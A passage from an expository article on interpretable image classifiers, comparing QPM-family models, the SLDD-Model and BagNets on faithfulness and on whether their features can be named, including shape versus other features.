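$$C = \frac{\text{mean with attribute} - \text{mean without}}{\text{maximum} - \text{minimum}}$$

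Some features matched colours, others matched shapes such as a needle-like bill, and others matched no particular attribute. The final layer used the needle-bill feature for all four species that commonly have such a bill, which supports the match. Even a good match is only a correlation, though, because the needle-billed species may also share a colour or a posture. To find out which of these the feature responds to, someone would have to alter only the bill.

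### Comparing two classes

The successor *QPM* makes the final layer simpler still. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, give every class exactly five features and remove the weights, so the logit is just their sum:

$$y^c = \sum_{d \in S_c} f_d$$

$S_c$ is the set of five features for class c, and $f_d$ is the value of feature d. An optimisation program chooses the sets so that each feature correlates with its classes, the selected features differ from one another and no two classes have the same five. Accuracy was 85.1% on the birds and 74.2% on ImageNet, slightly higher than the SLDD-Model's in the same comparison.

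If two classes share four features, those four cancel when one logit is subtracted from the other. In one trained model, "Rottweiler" and "Doberman" differed only in a feature for the head. When a Doberman's head was missing from a picture, the model classified the picture as "Rottweiler", a mistake that a reader of the explanation could have predicted. This is an advantage over a heat map, although a single example doesn't show how often people could make such predictions.

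The word "head" still gives only a location. A Doberman's head differs from a Rottweiler's in shape, but markings and fur could also matter. In another pair, the feature that distinguished two species of cowbird was a red eye, which is easy to name and has little to do with shape.

Norrenbrock and colleagues also measured whether the models give similar features to the bird species that are most similar according to people's attribute labels. QPM scored 47.9%, an ordinary ResNet-50 34.0% and the SLDD-Model 29.2%. Using five features instead of 2,048 evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will relate the classes as people would expect.

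Later versions keep the short sum and change other parts. *CHiQPM* (2025) also uses 50 features, with five per class, and was up to 1.2 points more accurate than the SLDD-Model with one common architecture. *DINO-QPM* (2026) applies the same kind of layer to features derived from DINOv2, whose weights stay frozen.

### One feature with several meanings

Using so few features can make each one harder to name. With 200 bird species, five features per species and 50 features in total, each feature is used for 20 species on average. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the average rises to 100. A hundred classes are unlikely to share one property that a person could name.

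In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a QPM on birds and cars together. The model used many features for both, although birds and cars have little in common except colour. For each feature, they recorded which channels inside the network were active when the feature responded. They then grouped the pictures by these channels and split the feature into one concept per group. This separated the birds from the cars perfectly for every shared feature.

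The split also removed some false evidence. If a feature responds to both wings and bumpers, a wing raises the logits of cars too. After the split, a wing no longer raises those logits, so the model can rule out more classes. To measure this, Norrenbrock and colleagues had the model return a list of possible labels long enough to include the right one 88% of the time. On ImageNet, the lists were 66% as long as before the split.

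Shorter lists show that the concepts are useful distinctions for the model, but people may still have no name for them. Using the split to explain a single picture is also a problem, because MonoQPM chooses the concept according to which of the feature's classes has the highest logit, so that the top label never changes. If the model mistook a bird for a car class that uses the wing-and-bumper feature, the explanation would be "bumper", which would sound like a reason for the label even though MonoQPM had chosen it because of the label.

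### Relations between parts

Advocates of shape can rightly reply that the patch evidence in BagNets may be exact, but it doesn't show how the parts of an object relate to each other. Brendel and Bethge themselves note that five separate wheels with no frame or saddle would carry more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

The limit doesn't depend on training. Suppose each wheel fits in one patch, two small wheels contribute 4 to the score, and two large ones contribute 6. A small wheel then contributes 2 and a large one 3, so one of each must contribute 5. The network can't accept both matching pairs and reject the mismatched one, because the mismatched pair always scores halfway between them. A program that measures the wheels' diameters could check whether their ratio is close to 1. BagNets show the same weakness in practice by failing almost completely on visual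 anagrams, which differ only in the arrangement of their tiles.

This objection doesn't apply to the SLDD-Model or QPM. Their features come from a deep network that covers the whole picture, so a single feature could respond to two matching wheels joined by a frame. But the final sum would include only that feature's value, which wouldn't show the relation between the parts. BagNets show exactly where the evidence is, but they can't use such relations.

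Patches are also often hard to name, though some, such as fingers, lettering or a red eye, are easy. Some shape measures are hard to name too, such as the higher Fourier ratios of an outline. A defined shape measure has an advantage here only if its definition means something to the reader, as the definition of circularity does.

### The path and the features

When the path from features to output is simple, we can tell exactly how much each feature contributed. This doesn't require shape, since BagNets do it with patches and QPM does it with five learned features of any kind. But explicit shape helps little without such a path. For example, once a network has mixed an outline's corner coordinates through several layers, it is hard to tell how much each coordinate contributed.

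The kind of feature matters when a reader wants to predict how the classifier would treat a different picture. Even if the sum is exact, a reader who mistakes a stripe feature for a circle feature will make wrong predictions about plain circles. Norrenbrock and colleagues cite an extreme case from work on prototype networks, in which a model represented birds entirely by their similarity to pictures of cars. The final sum was still simple, but its terms were useless as reasons for the classification.

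Most of the gain in faithfulness therefore comes from the simple path, which doesn't require global shape. The gain in meaning depends on the features. A defined shape measure is one good way to get it, especially when the decision depends on proportions or on how parts fit together, but a named colour or a wavelet with a known width and direction can do the same for other decisions. None of these studies gives people two versions of the same short sum, one with shape features and one with other features, so we can't use them to measure how much shape adds once the path is simple.
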